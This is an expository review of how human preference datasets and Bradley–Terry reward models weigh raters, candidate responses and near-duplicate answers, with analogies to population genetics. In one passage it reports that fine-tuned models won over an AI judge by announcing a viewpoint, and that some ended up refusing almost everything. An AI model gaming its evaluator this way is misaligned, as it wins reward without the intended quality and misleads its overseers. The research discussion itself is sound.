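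Sorensen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. A person's past ratings predicted their other ratings best, followed by a written profile of their values, with demographics usually last. Demographics improved predictions only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation helped a lot. Grouping people by profile also predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. The study's PRISM data was too small for firm conclusions, so most of this evidence concerns ratings and opinions rather than choices between AI responses.

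Ratings can exaggerate how much individuals disagree about values. Some people give everything low marks, and a model that sees rater identifiers can learn this habit. In a comparison, the habit lowers both responses equally and cancels out. This may partly explain why Eldagla and colleagues found almost no benefit from personal weights in Community Alignment and PRISM, while Orlikowski and colleagues found a large benefit from identifiers.

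Other recent studies also find that demographics have modest effects. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about US elections. The strongest link was between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no label, V squared is the share of variance that ideology accounts for, which is about 7% here. Some of the total variance comes from differences between the posts, so ideology would account for a larger share of the disagreement between people. For political affiliation and the "conspiracy" label, V was 0.07, or about 0.5% of the variance.

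In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people, mostly in the US and UK, chose between two actions in everyday scenarios, with ten people per scenario. Overall, demographic groups chose the action that showed a given trait at similar rates, but two groups with the same overall rate could still disagree about particular scenarios.

Ali and colleagues found clearer differences between groups, but also plenty of disagreement within them. On toxicity, agreement within the six groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

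Demographic groups could still determine the leading axis, even if they explain little of the variance in ratings. In Novembre and colleagues' data, the two components that recovered the map of Europe accounted for very little of the genetic variance, but they came first because the rest was spread thinly over a huge number of directions. The same could happen with raters. If ideology nudges hundreds of choices slightly in a consistent direction, while personal quirks are unrelated from one choice to the next, ideology could be the first rater axis even if it explains little of any single choice. But if individuals in every group differ strongly along a few common dimensions, such as how much detail they like, those dimensions will come first and the demographic mix will have little effect on them. The success of Sorensen and colleagues' two profile groups on DICES suggests that such dimensions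 exist for judgements of safety.

Balancing demographics may not make the axes representative. Suppose half the people in every age, gender and ethnic group prefer detailed answers, but 80% of a recruitment website's users in each group do. A sample from the website could match the census exactly, and 80% of it would still prefer detail. An 80/20 split has less variance than an even one, so the variance along that axis would shrink, and an unrelated axis could move ahead of it. Weighting by age, gender or ethnicity could not correct this, because the website's users are skewed by the same amount in every group.

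## How prompts and candidate responses limit what can be learned

Even a perfectly representative set of raters can only choose between the responses they see. If both responses in every pair are secular, the raters' choices can't show a preference about religion. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences, which concern features that differ between the two responses in a pair, from expressed preferences, which concern features that predict which response raters chose. Raters can express only measurable preferences, so the prompts and candidate responses limit which preferences their choices can show.

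### Absent, rare and tangled contrasts

In a linear reward model, the chance that the first response wins is σ(*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …), where σ is the logistic function, *z*₁ is how much the two responses differ on a first feature, say religiosity, and *w*₁ is how much raters favor that feature. If the two responses in every pair are equally religious, *z*₁ is always zero, so *w*₁ drops out of the formula and any value of it fits the data equally well. A trained reward model will still score a prayer and a secular condolence differently, but the difference will come from its earlier training as a language model or from other features that resemble religiosity, because raters never chose between responses that differed in religiosity.

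A preference is hard to estimate when the responses being compared rarely differ on the relevant trait. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, religiosity differs by one unit in 1% of them, and the choices are close to even. Each of those 100 comparisons adds about ¼ to the statistical information about *w*₁, for a total of 25, so the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.2. A true weight of 0.2 would make the more religious response win 55% of the time, but an analyst couldn't reliably distinguish that from no preference. If religiosity differed by one unit in 30% of comparisons, the standard error would be about 0.04 and the same preference would be easy to detect.

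Features that always vary together cause a different problem. If every religious response is also the more formal one, the data determine only the sum of the weights on the two features. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, may have seen this problem when they trained a language model on pairs containing one of its own responses and one from another model. When an AI rated the model's own response higher in every pair, the trained model averaged 23.4 on three benchmarks, compared with 29.4 when either response could be rated higher. The researchers suspect that the model learned superficial marks of each source instead of what made a response good.

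He and colleagues also got better benchmark results by keeping prompts on which different models' responses scored about the same, and response pairs with moderate score gaps. These filters may well improve general performance, but they also change which features vary, and the study didn't examine that effect.

### Ascertainment in genetics

Geneticists face the same limit. A site in the genome that doesn't vary in the sample cannot affect any principal component, and McVean removes such sites before running PCA. The problem is harder when a site does vary in the sample but was never chosen as a marker because it didn't vary in the discovery panel, the group of people used to find markers. Geneticists call how markers are selected ascertainment, and when the panel is small, it misses many rare variants.

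McVean's analysis of this problem is fairly reassuring. A mutation now counts only if it lies on a branch that belongs to both the sample's family tree and the panel's. His similarity formula divides by the total branch length, which is now shorter, so all the similarities grow. The other changes to the formula largely cancel out, so the plot keeps nearly the same layout on a larger scale. He checked this by simulating three populations with 100 genomes each, using markers found in a panel of 4, 8 and 4 additional genomes. The layout held even when the panel consisted of two genomes from a single population.

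He makes an exception for very strongly biased panels, such as two genomes from one of several very divergent populations. Suppose populations A, B and C separated so long ago that any two genomes from A share an ancestor more recent than the split. If the panel is two genomes from A, a place becomes a marker only if they differ there. The mutation that caused the difference must have arisen within A after the split, so nobody in B or C carries it. B and C therefore look identical at every marker, and the axis separating them disappears, however different they really are.

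Preference data probably resemble the exception more than the rule. McVean's simulated populations, like real human ones, share much of their ancestry, so a position in the genome that varies in one population often varies in the others too. The features of a response have no similar link, so a set of candidates can vary a lot in length and tone without varying in religiosity.

### What people chose and what models offered

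*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* is the most direct test of whether language models give raters a wide enough variety of responses. It uses two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance, political participation).

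In a small initial study, about 200 people in each of five countries judged ready-made responses and wrote their own ideal answers to some prompts. Two dimensions separated people's preferences best, so 70% of the main survey's prompts used them. For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel ideas or help with a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses to each. Two of the four represented opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default response of the language model Llama-3.3-70B.

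People scored 1 for choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response, 0.5 for the balanced one, and 0 for the traditional or survival one. Their average scores gave each person a position on both dimensions. In every country the scores centred on "balanced", with many people in each of the four quadrants. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced response. In English, almost all the models' scores were in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. To compare the two groups, the researchers took the lowest score that any model reached on each dimension, and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

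The 41% figure covers only the cases where participants didn't choose the default response, which is the ordinary model answer, so it doesn't show that 59% of people dislike what models write. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, when picking at random would give 25%. The researchers reasonably excluded these choices because the default was usually secular-rational or self-expressive, which gave those values two of the four responses.

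Part of the spread in people's scores may also be noise. If the prompts divided evenly between the two dimensions, each person made about seven choices on each, and the average American had fewer than three left after the exclusion. With so few choices, picking at random among the other three responses would give scores a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model's score is an average over all the prompts, so chance alone would make the models' scores cluster more tightly than people's. Scoring each person twice, on separate halves of their choices, would show how much of the spread is stable.

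### Asking for diverse answers

The evidence about the models' own responses doesn't depend on the human scores. Raters usually see at most four candidates, so the researchers drew sets of four responses from each model, checked how often a set contained at least one response with a given value, and averaged the results across models.

| Value | Ordinary sampling | Negatively correlated sampling |
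|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

Ordinary sampling draws each response independently. Raising the temperature did not reliably make the values expressed in the responses more varied. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four responses GPT-4o produced by ordinary sampling began with "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind.

For negatively correlated sampling, the researchers told a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any. GPT-4o produced one response that suggested starting with five minutes of the task and another that said life isn't all about productivity. Independent sampling can't easily match this variety just by drawing more responses. If each draw has a 4% chance of being traditional, four draws include a traditional response 15% of the time, and it takes 23 draws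 to reach 60%. In practice it would take more, because some prompts hardly ever produce one.

The languages of a dataset's prompts also influence which preferences it can measure. When prompted in Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

The researchers then tested whether models could learn each value from different kinds of candidate responses. They made three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. One dataset had ordinary responses from Llama-3.3-70B, another had PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third had negatively correlated responses from Llama-3.3-70B. They discarded the human choices and had GPT-4o pick the response that best showed a target value, such as traditional values. They then trained two Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the untrained models on 608 new prompts. A win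 rate of 50% means training changed nothing.

The table gives win rates for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model after direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Target value | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
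| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

In every row, one model asked for diverse values beat 21 models sampled independently. The paper summarises the results for all its fine-tuning methods as a rise in win rate from near chance to around 70–90%. Most results fit that summary, but win rates for secular-rational values reached only 55–70%. The models already gave secular-rational answers by default, so training had less room to shift them. Giving a model ten examples in its prompt, without any training, worked much less well, and for survival values the smaller model's win rate stayed below 50%.

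### What an AI judge can establish

GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and scored the trained models. Using the same judge for both suits the negative finding, because the experiment tested whether the candidates varied enough for a model to learn a preference. A judge that always looks for the most traditional response gives a model about as clear a signal as it could get, whereas people also care about accuracy, length and much else. If such consistent choices barely changed the models, choices by real raters with similar tastes would probably do no better with the same candidates. The judge's errors also matter less than usual, because the trained models only had to learn what the judge rewards.

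The positive finding is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge. They tested only two dimensions, and the experiment doesn't show that training a model on people's own choices would work as well as training it on the judge's. On 120 comparisons they labelled by hand, GPT-4o scored 85.8% for the traditional dimension and 78.3% for the survival one, with half marks for some errors involving ties.

Some results also suggest that a model can score well with the judge without acquiring the intended value. With one reinforcement-learning method, models steered towards traditional or survival values tended to end up refusing to answer, and some answered "no" to almost everything until the researchers kept them closer to their original behaviour. In one published example, a model steered towards secular-rational values opened with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and called itself a critical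 thinker. Announcing a viewpoint in this way may be enough to win a comparison. When the researchers later used negatively correlated sampling to collect Community Alignment, they told the model to leave out such phrases.

### Reading features from response pairs

The experiments above start from two known dimensions. Movva and colleagues wanted to find out what a dataset can measure without choosing the dimensions in advance. Their method has four steps:

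1. Turn each response into an embedding, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference using 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A feature's sign shows which response has more of it.
3. Have a language model name each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong. A second language model then uses the name to label 300 other pairs. Discard the name if these labels don't correlate significantly with the feature's values.
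4. Use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the chance of winning, holding length constant.

The first three steps don't use the raters' choices, so they describe measurable preferences. A developer could run them before paying any raters. The fourth step uses the choices to find the expressed preferences.

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets, after removing non-English conversations and prompts with objectively correct answers. On average, the features predicted choices with an AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a reward model reached 0.766. They report that the features capture 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing, a large share given that about four features are active per pair. Some of the remaining third may reflect accuracy, which they think text embeddings are unlikely to capture.

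They also tried principal components in place of the autoencoder's features, with the rest of the method unchanged. On average, only 4.9 of the 32 components got a name that passed the test, compared with 19.6 of the autoencoder's features, so names given to response axes found by PCA may be unreliable. The autoencoder's names are also imperfect, since the average correlation between the labels and the features was only 0.33.

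Raters in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to talk to the model about their values, but the features in the two datasets capture different things. In PRISM, they mostly capture whether a response engages with the prompt at all. For example, when the prompt is about abortion or religion, one response gives substantive information and the other declines. In Community Alignment, the features capture the content of the advice, such as whether it mentions social justice or the environment, or whether it offers concrete steps or a change of mindset.

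Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the designers generated candidates. That seems likely, since 21 models presumably differ in what they refuse, while one model writing four answers at once will seldom refuse in only one of them. But the datasets also differ in their raters and prompts. Community Alignment's raters began with prompts written by a language model, which was instructed to avoid subjects including politics, health, misinformation and civil rights. Avoiding these subjects would probably reduce refusals too. It also limits any rater axes, because the overlap between raters comes from these ready-made prompts. Raters could bring up politics in their own prompts, but usually no other rater worked on the same prompt.

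### When datasets disagree

The same kind of response can win in one dataset and lose in another. The table shows how some features change a response's predicted win rate, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
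| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Arena's voters penalise refusals, while HH-RLHF's raters penalise responses that go along with violent or illegal requests. These are not exactly the same feature, because each dataset has its own autoencoder, so Movva and colleagues had a language model label a common list of features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. The datasets still conflicted. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on Arena but had the largest negative effect of any listed feature in PRISM.

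Two datasets can give opposite signs for the same feature even when their raters have the same values. Suppose raters prefer a refusal 80% of the time when a request is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is harmless. If 80% of the refusals in a dataset are responses to dangerous requests, refusals win 66% of comparisons. If only 20% are, refusals win 24% and the sign flips.

This probably doesn't explain everything about Arena. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest refusals and found that voters had mostly rejected correct refusals of toxic requests in favour of unsafe answers. A reward model trained on Arena picked the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on a test where guessing would score 25%. Reversing the choices in 1,000 of these pairs raised its score to 46.2% without measurable harm to its other abilities. So a fairly small set of comparisons can determine which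 end of an axis a reward model favours.

Asking for diverse values also doesn't guarantee that raters will disagree mainly about values. In Community Alignment, raters differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs or bullet points, and their tastes varied about twice as much on this feature as on the next. Most preferred bullets, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Fitting each person's taste for paragraphs raised the AUC by at most 1.1 points, so personalising helped only slightly.

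### The sustainability feature

Sustainability has the largest effect in the table. In Community Alignment, a response that emphasised eco-friendly options was 34 points less likely to win, and the feature appeared in 13% of pairs. Someone who saw this on a value axis might conclude that the raters were hostile to environmentalism.

Movva and colleagues doubt this, because most raters who gave a political position were in the centre or on the left, and only about 16% of all raters placed themselves on the right. After reading examples, they concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. Someone who cares a lot about the environment may still reject an eco-friendly suggestion when asking for a gift idea, because it doesn't answer the question.

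The request for diverse values may have created this axis. When a model has to write several answers with different values to a prompt that has little to do with values, it has to make them differ in some way, and sustainability is an easy difference to add. Four ordinary responses to the same prompt would probably all have left sustainability out, so the dataset would have held almost no evidence about it. Nobody has tested this directly, but one could test it by generating both kinds of candidates for the same prompts and counting the mentions of sustainability.

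The responses offered to raters may have lowered the effect further. In the first turn of each conversation, Community Alignment's raters saw three negatively correlated responses and one default response. The default was by far the most popular option in the YouGov survey. If Community Alignment's raters also preferred it, traits typical of the other three responses, including sustainability, would tend to appear in rejected responses.

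Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to penalize sustainability on every prompt, even when a user asks how to plant a sustainable garden. Negatively correlated sampling makes more preferences measurable, but those preferences may reflect raters' views about relevance. Movva and colleagues suggest that developers look for such features and sample responses that guard against them. For sustainability, that would mean including prompts where it matters.

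### Agreeableness in three datasets

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether human feedback teaches models to flatter people. They compared how far responses in three datasets validate what the user has said, using conversations in which the user makes a claim. A language model graded each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a separate check, its grades matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 responses.

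The last column below, calculated from their figures, leaves out the pairs in which both responses were equally agreeable.

| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equal | Chosen response less agreeable | Gap (points) | More agreeable response won, where they differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 52% |

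When two responses differed in how agreeable they were, raters chose the more agreeable one equally often in HH-RLHF and Arena. The gap is larger in HH-RLHF only because its candidate responses differed in this way more often, not because its raters favored agreement more.

In Community Alignment, the two responses were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, the most of any dataset, even though its designers had asked for diverse responses. A single model wrote all the candidates, and its answers apparently varied more in content than in how readily they agreed with the user. When the responses did differ in agreeableness, raters also had a weaker preference for the more agreeable one. If the responses had differed as often as HH-RLHF's, the same preference would have produced a gap of about 3 points, so the shortage of differing pairs explains some of the low figure but not most of it.

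Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how each dataset was collected also matters. Arena's voters rank models on an open website, HH-RLHF's raters judge as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment's raters may approach the task with values in mind. The gap in favour of agreeable responses also varied with the kind of claim the user made. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. For valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in Arena and HH-RLHF and 4 in Community Alignment. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so Community Alignment's −2.3 may not differ from zero.

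## How a single reward score weighs raters and responses

A reward model trained on any of these datasets gives each response one score, even when raters disagreed about it. With enough data, the model ranks responses by their average win rate, which is the share of comparisons a response wins, averaged over the raters and competing responses in the dataset. Changing the mix of either can therefore reverse the ranking.

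### The average win rate

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for reward models that use the Bradley–Terry formula. The average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks them above a rival. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

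Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, added an equation for the scores themselves. For each response *x*,

W(*x*) = λ*r*(*x*) + Ŵ(*x*).

W(*x*) is the average win rate of *x* in the data, counting *x* as tying with itself, and *r*(*x*) is its fitted reward. Ŵ(*x*) is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that *x* beats *y*, averaged over every response *y*. The small positive number λ sets the strength of a penalty on large rewards. Without the penalty, a response that won every comparison would need an infinite reward. (Working from their loss function gives λ divided by the number of responses instead of λ, but this doesn't affect the ranking.) The right-hand side is the same increasing function of *r*(*x*) for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate always gets a higher reward.

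Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses. Group 1 ranks A over B over C, group 2 ranks B over C over A, and 60% of raters belong to group 1. If everyone chooses according to their ranking, the win rates are:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.567 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.633 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.300 |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. With λ close to zero, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but in the data B wins only 40% of the time. B leads because it always beats C, while A beats C only 60% of the time. If the designer had left C out, A would have led by 0.55 to 0.45.

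Either kind of sampling can put A first.

| Sample | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% from group 1 | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.300 |
| 70% from group 1 | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.267 |
| 60% from group 1, plus three near-copies of A | 0.533 | 0.517 | 0.350 |

A takes the lead once more than two thirds of the raters come from group 1. The last row has the same raters as the first, but the dataset contains A and three copies of it. Each copy is an extra opponent that A ties with but B beats only 40% of the time. Two copies would bring A and B level, and the third puts A ahead.

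When several raters compare the same pair of responses, some developers train only on the majority choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model then ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the original example, this puts A first because a majority prefers it to both B and C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If everyone in group 1 claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.433 and A would lead.

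### Strong and weak preferences

When raters choose consistently, a response's average win rate is the average of the percentile ranks they give it. Raters in group 1 place A first of three, for a score of 0.833 (two wins plus half a win for the tie with itself, divided by three). Raters in group 2 place it last, for a score of 0.167. Weighting these scores by 60% and 40% gives 0.567, as in the table. Because only rank counts, a rater who loves A contributes the same amount as one who barely prefers it.

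Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the customers who give feedback have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose they make up 80% of raters and each loses 1 unit of benefit from reading about it, while each low-income student gains 10. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 1.2, but a response that does so wins only 20% of comparisons, so training discourages mentioning it.

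The average reward isn't always a better guide. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They prove that the two rankings agree when raters' departures from the average reward follow the same random pattern for every response. That assumption may be reasonable for careless mistakes, but it fails in the Pell Grant example, where the departures depend on raters' income and on one particular topic.

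The average win rate can also favour compromises that nobody likes much. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward (1, against 1.33 for the others) but the highest average win rate. They beat each alternative only 50.3% of the time, but later training can magnify this small lead.

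*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses was similar whether raters disagreed or agreed about which was better, even when the model had trained on every rater's choice. A large gap is therefore poor evidence that raters agreed.

The score also averages over the instructions that raters received. In HH-RLHF, some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data, and one on both, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model did so 3.7% of the time, and the combined model did so 25.1% of the time.

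They then tried a model that predicts a range of scores for each response and judged responses by the bottom of that range. This cut the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. When they used the middle of the range instead, the same model did worse than the standard one, at 32.1%. The improvement came from treating disagreement as a reason for caution, which makes more sense for safety than for matters of taste.

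### How far the rule applies

The choice of alternatives doesn't always change the ranking. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of the American public. They estimated how much each group of respondents valued each option, then varied how often each option appeared as an opponent. The ranking by average win rate could change on 306 questions (20%), and the top option on 136 (9%). In half of the cases where the ranking changed, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough.

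These results depend on estimated rewards for broad groups, not on actual comparisons, but they suggest that a reversal like the one with A and B is neither extremely rare nor typical. Survey designers also write a short list of distinct options, whereas a language model can produce any number of similar responses.

The proof that rewards follow average win rates also assumes that each response's score can be set independently of the others. A real reward model calculates every score from the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe how this can make it contradict even a unanimous preference. Suppose three responses have 100, 110 and 200 words, and every rater likes the 200-word response best and the 110-word one least. If the model's score can only be proportional to length, it does best by rewarding longer responses, because that gets both comparisons with the 200-word response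 right. It then scores the 110-word response above the 100-word one, even though every rater prefers the 100-word one.

The proof also assumes that the designer draws the two responses in a pair independently from the same pool. If the designer engineers the pairs or uses negatively correlated sampling, different responses can be compared against different alternatives, and the ranking may not follow raw win rates. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define distortion as the best achievable average benefit to users divided by the average benefit that training achieves, in the worst case. They find that the standard method's distortion has no upper limit when the designer draws the two responses in a correlated way and training must keep the language model close to its starting point. Because this result concerns the worst case, it provides little information about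 how much benefit users typically lose when the designer asks for diverse responses.

Gölz and colleagues find that when users nearly always choose the response they prefer, the standard method's worst case is at least about twice as bad as the best that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user. This is true even with independent draws and no limit on how far training can move the model. They add that leaderboards such as Arena's, which fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes, in effect rank language models by average win rate.

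### Near-copies of a response

Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an existing response barely changes any reward. Formally, for any tolerance δ there must be a distance ε such that, if a new response is within ε of an existing one, their rewards differ by at most δ and no existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

The standard method fails this test even with exact copies, because copying a response can help one of its rivals. In the proof, 40% of raters favour *a* over *b* over *c*, 30% favour *c* over *a* over *b*, and 30% favour *b* over *c* over *a*, with some randomness in their choices. At first *a* leads *b* by 0.53 to 0.50. Adding a single copy of *c* puts *b* ahead by 0.54 to 0.51, because *b* does better against *c* than *a* does.

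Near-copies are likely in preference data because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, a language model tends to produce a few kinds of answer in many wordings. The number of versions of each in the dataset depends on the model, any filtering, and how many responses the designer requests. Developers can merge exact duplicates fairly easily, but paraphrases are harder to find.

Procaccia and colleagues' solution is to give each response a weight based on how unusual it is. They treat embeddings as points in a space of possible responses, and a response's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. In the training loss, they multiply the term for each pair by the weights of both responses. The reward then follows a weighted average win rate,

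W*ᵥ*(*x*) = Σ *v*(*y*) × P(*x* beats *y*),

where *v*(*y*) is the weight of response *y* and the weights add up to 1.

In their illustration, the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a fourth response very close to one of the responses weighted 0.375, the original's weight drops to 0.025 and the new one gets 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, close to the 0.375 that the original had alone, and the difference shrinks as the new response gets closer to the original.

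If A, B and C each represented a third of the space, A and its three near-copies would share one third, and B would lead again, by about 0.633 to 0.567. But the method would not correct the mix of raters, so recruiting 70% of raters from group 1 would still put A first.

The guarantee requires each rater to give similar rewards to responses with similar embeddings. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* showed that embeddings can place two opposite opinions close together if their wording is similar. The weighted method would then treat the opposing responses as duplicates and give both less weight.

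The guarantee also requires the data to match the true win rate for every pair of responses, but in practice each response often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses so that each group has more comparisons, though someone then has to decide which responses belong together.

Even when these conditions hold, the weights depend on the embedding and on which points count as possible responses. If A's region covered more than 60% of the space, and B and C split the rest, A would beat B even without copies. The method replaces weights that depend on the accidental number of copies with weights that the designer chooses through the geometry. This is an improvement if the geometry reflects differences that people care about.

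### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method using a language model, GPT-4o-mini, both to write the responses and to play the raters. The prompt was "Describe Paris", and each response focused on one topic. The simulated raters had these tastes:

| Share of raters | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
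| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

For the first dataset, the researchers drew the topics of each pair at random from food, art and romance. For the second, they added "restaurants", which is nearly the same topic as food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. They trained small neural networks on the embeddings and averaged the results over 20 runs.

With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. This matches the table of tastes. If raters always chose the topic they liked better, romance would lead art by 0.53 to 0.50 with three topics. Adding food as a fourth topic would put art ahead by 0.55 to 0.50, because 70% of raters prefer art to food and only 40% prefer romance to food. With the weighted method, the average rewards for the three original topics changed little between the datasets.

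The experiment shows that the effect still occurs when each response appears only once and a neural network has to generalise. But the researchers chose the topics and tastes to produce a reversal, and they say the experiment doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice. They also defined the space of possible responses as a cube with 1,500 dimensions, which may include many points that don't correspond to any sensible description of Paris. Romance also ranked first under a second, narrower definition.

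### Relatives and linked markers

Geneticists have a similar problem with duplication. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so nearby markers often carry nearly the same information. If a laboratory reads many markers in one stretch, that stretch can dominate a principal component. Close relatives can have the same effect. In Patterson and colleagues' data, relatives among the San produced a significant component. Geneticists therefore commonly keep only one member of each family and thin out linked markers before running PCA.

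When an analyst looks for rater axes, near-copies of a response act like linked markers in a genetic analysis. Ten comparisons between a blunt answer and a tactful one add ten similar columns to the table, so bluntness accounts for more of the variance. When the analyst looks for response axes, near-copies add similar rows instead, like relatives in a genetic sample. In both cases, removing or down-weighting duplicates would reduce their influence on the axes.

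The geneticists have an easier task because they can measure the overlap between two markers from the genomes in their own sample. The equivalent for preference data would be to check whether raters treat two responses alike when comparing each with other responses. Few datasets have enough comparisons per response for this, so the weighted method relies on embeddings instead.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

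If the average win rate can mislead, developers might prefer to estimate the average reward across raters. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can do this for every population from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two kinds of rater. Any method's error can be arbitrarily large, depending on the population.

This is because different populations can produce the same data. In each population below, raters choose response Y over response X two thirds of the time. Each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater's lead is Y's reward minus X's reward for that rater.

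| Population | Raters' leads for Y | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | Half 6.91, half −0.69 | 3.11 |
| 3 | 80% of raters 1.61, 20% −10 | −0.71 |

The first two follow Procaccia and colleagues' proof. In population 2, the half with strong preferences almost always choose Y. Raising their lead from 6.91 to 100 would hardly change their choices, but it would raise the average lead to about 50. Any method would receive the same two-thirds win rate in both cases, so it must give the same answer.

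In Population 3, even the order is wrong. Y wins most comparisons, but X has the higher average reward because a minority strongly prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the correct order when raters choose without randomness. Shirali and colleagues extended this result to any model in which the chance of choosing a response varies continuously with the difference in rewards.

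These proofs assume that the more consistently a rater picks a response, the more strongly they prefer it. A lead of 10 means that a rater picks the leading response more than 99.99% of the time. A careful rater with a mild preference could be that consistent too, so even perfect knowledge of each person's choices might not show how much they care.

### What more information can do

The impossibility result applies to anonymous data and arbitrary populations, so it doesn't rule out methods that use information about which choices came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that linking two choices by each rater is enough to estimate how much raters' rewards vary on a given pair, which allows an approximate correction to standard training. PRISM and Community Alignment make this linking possible.

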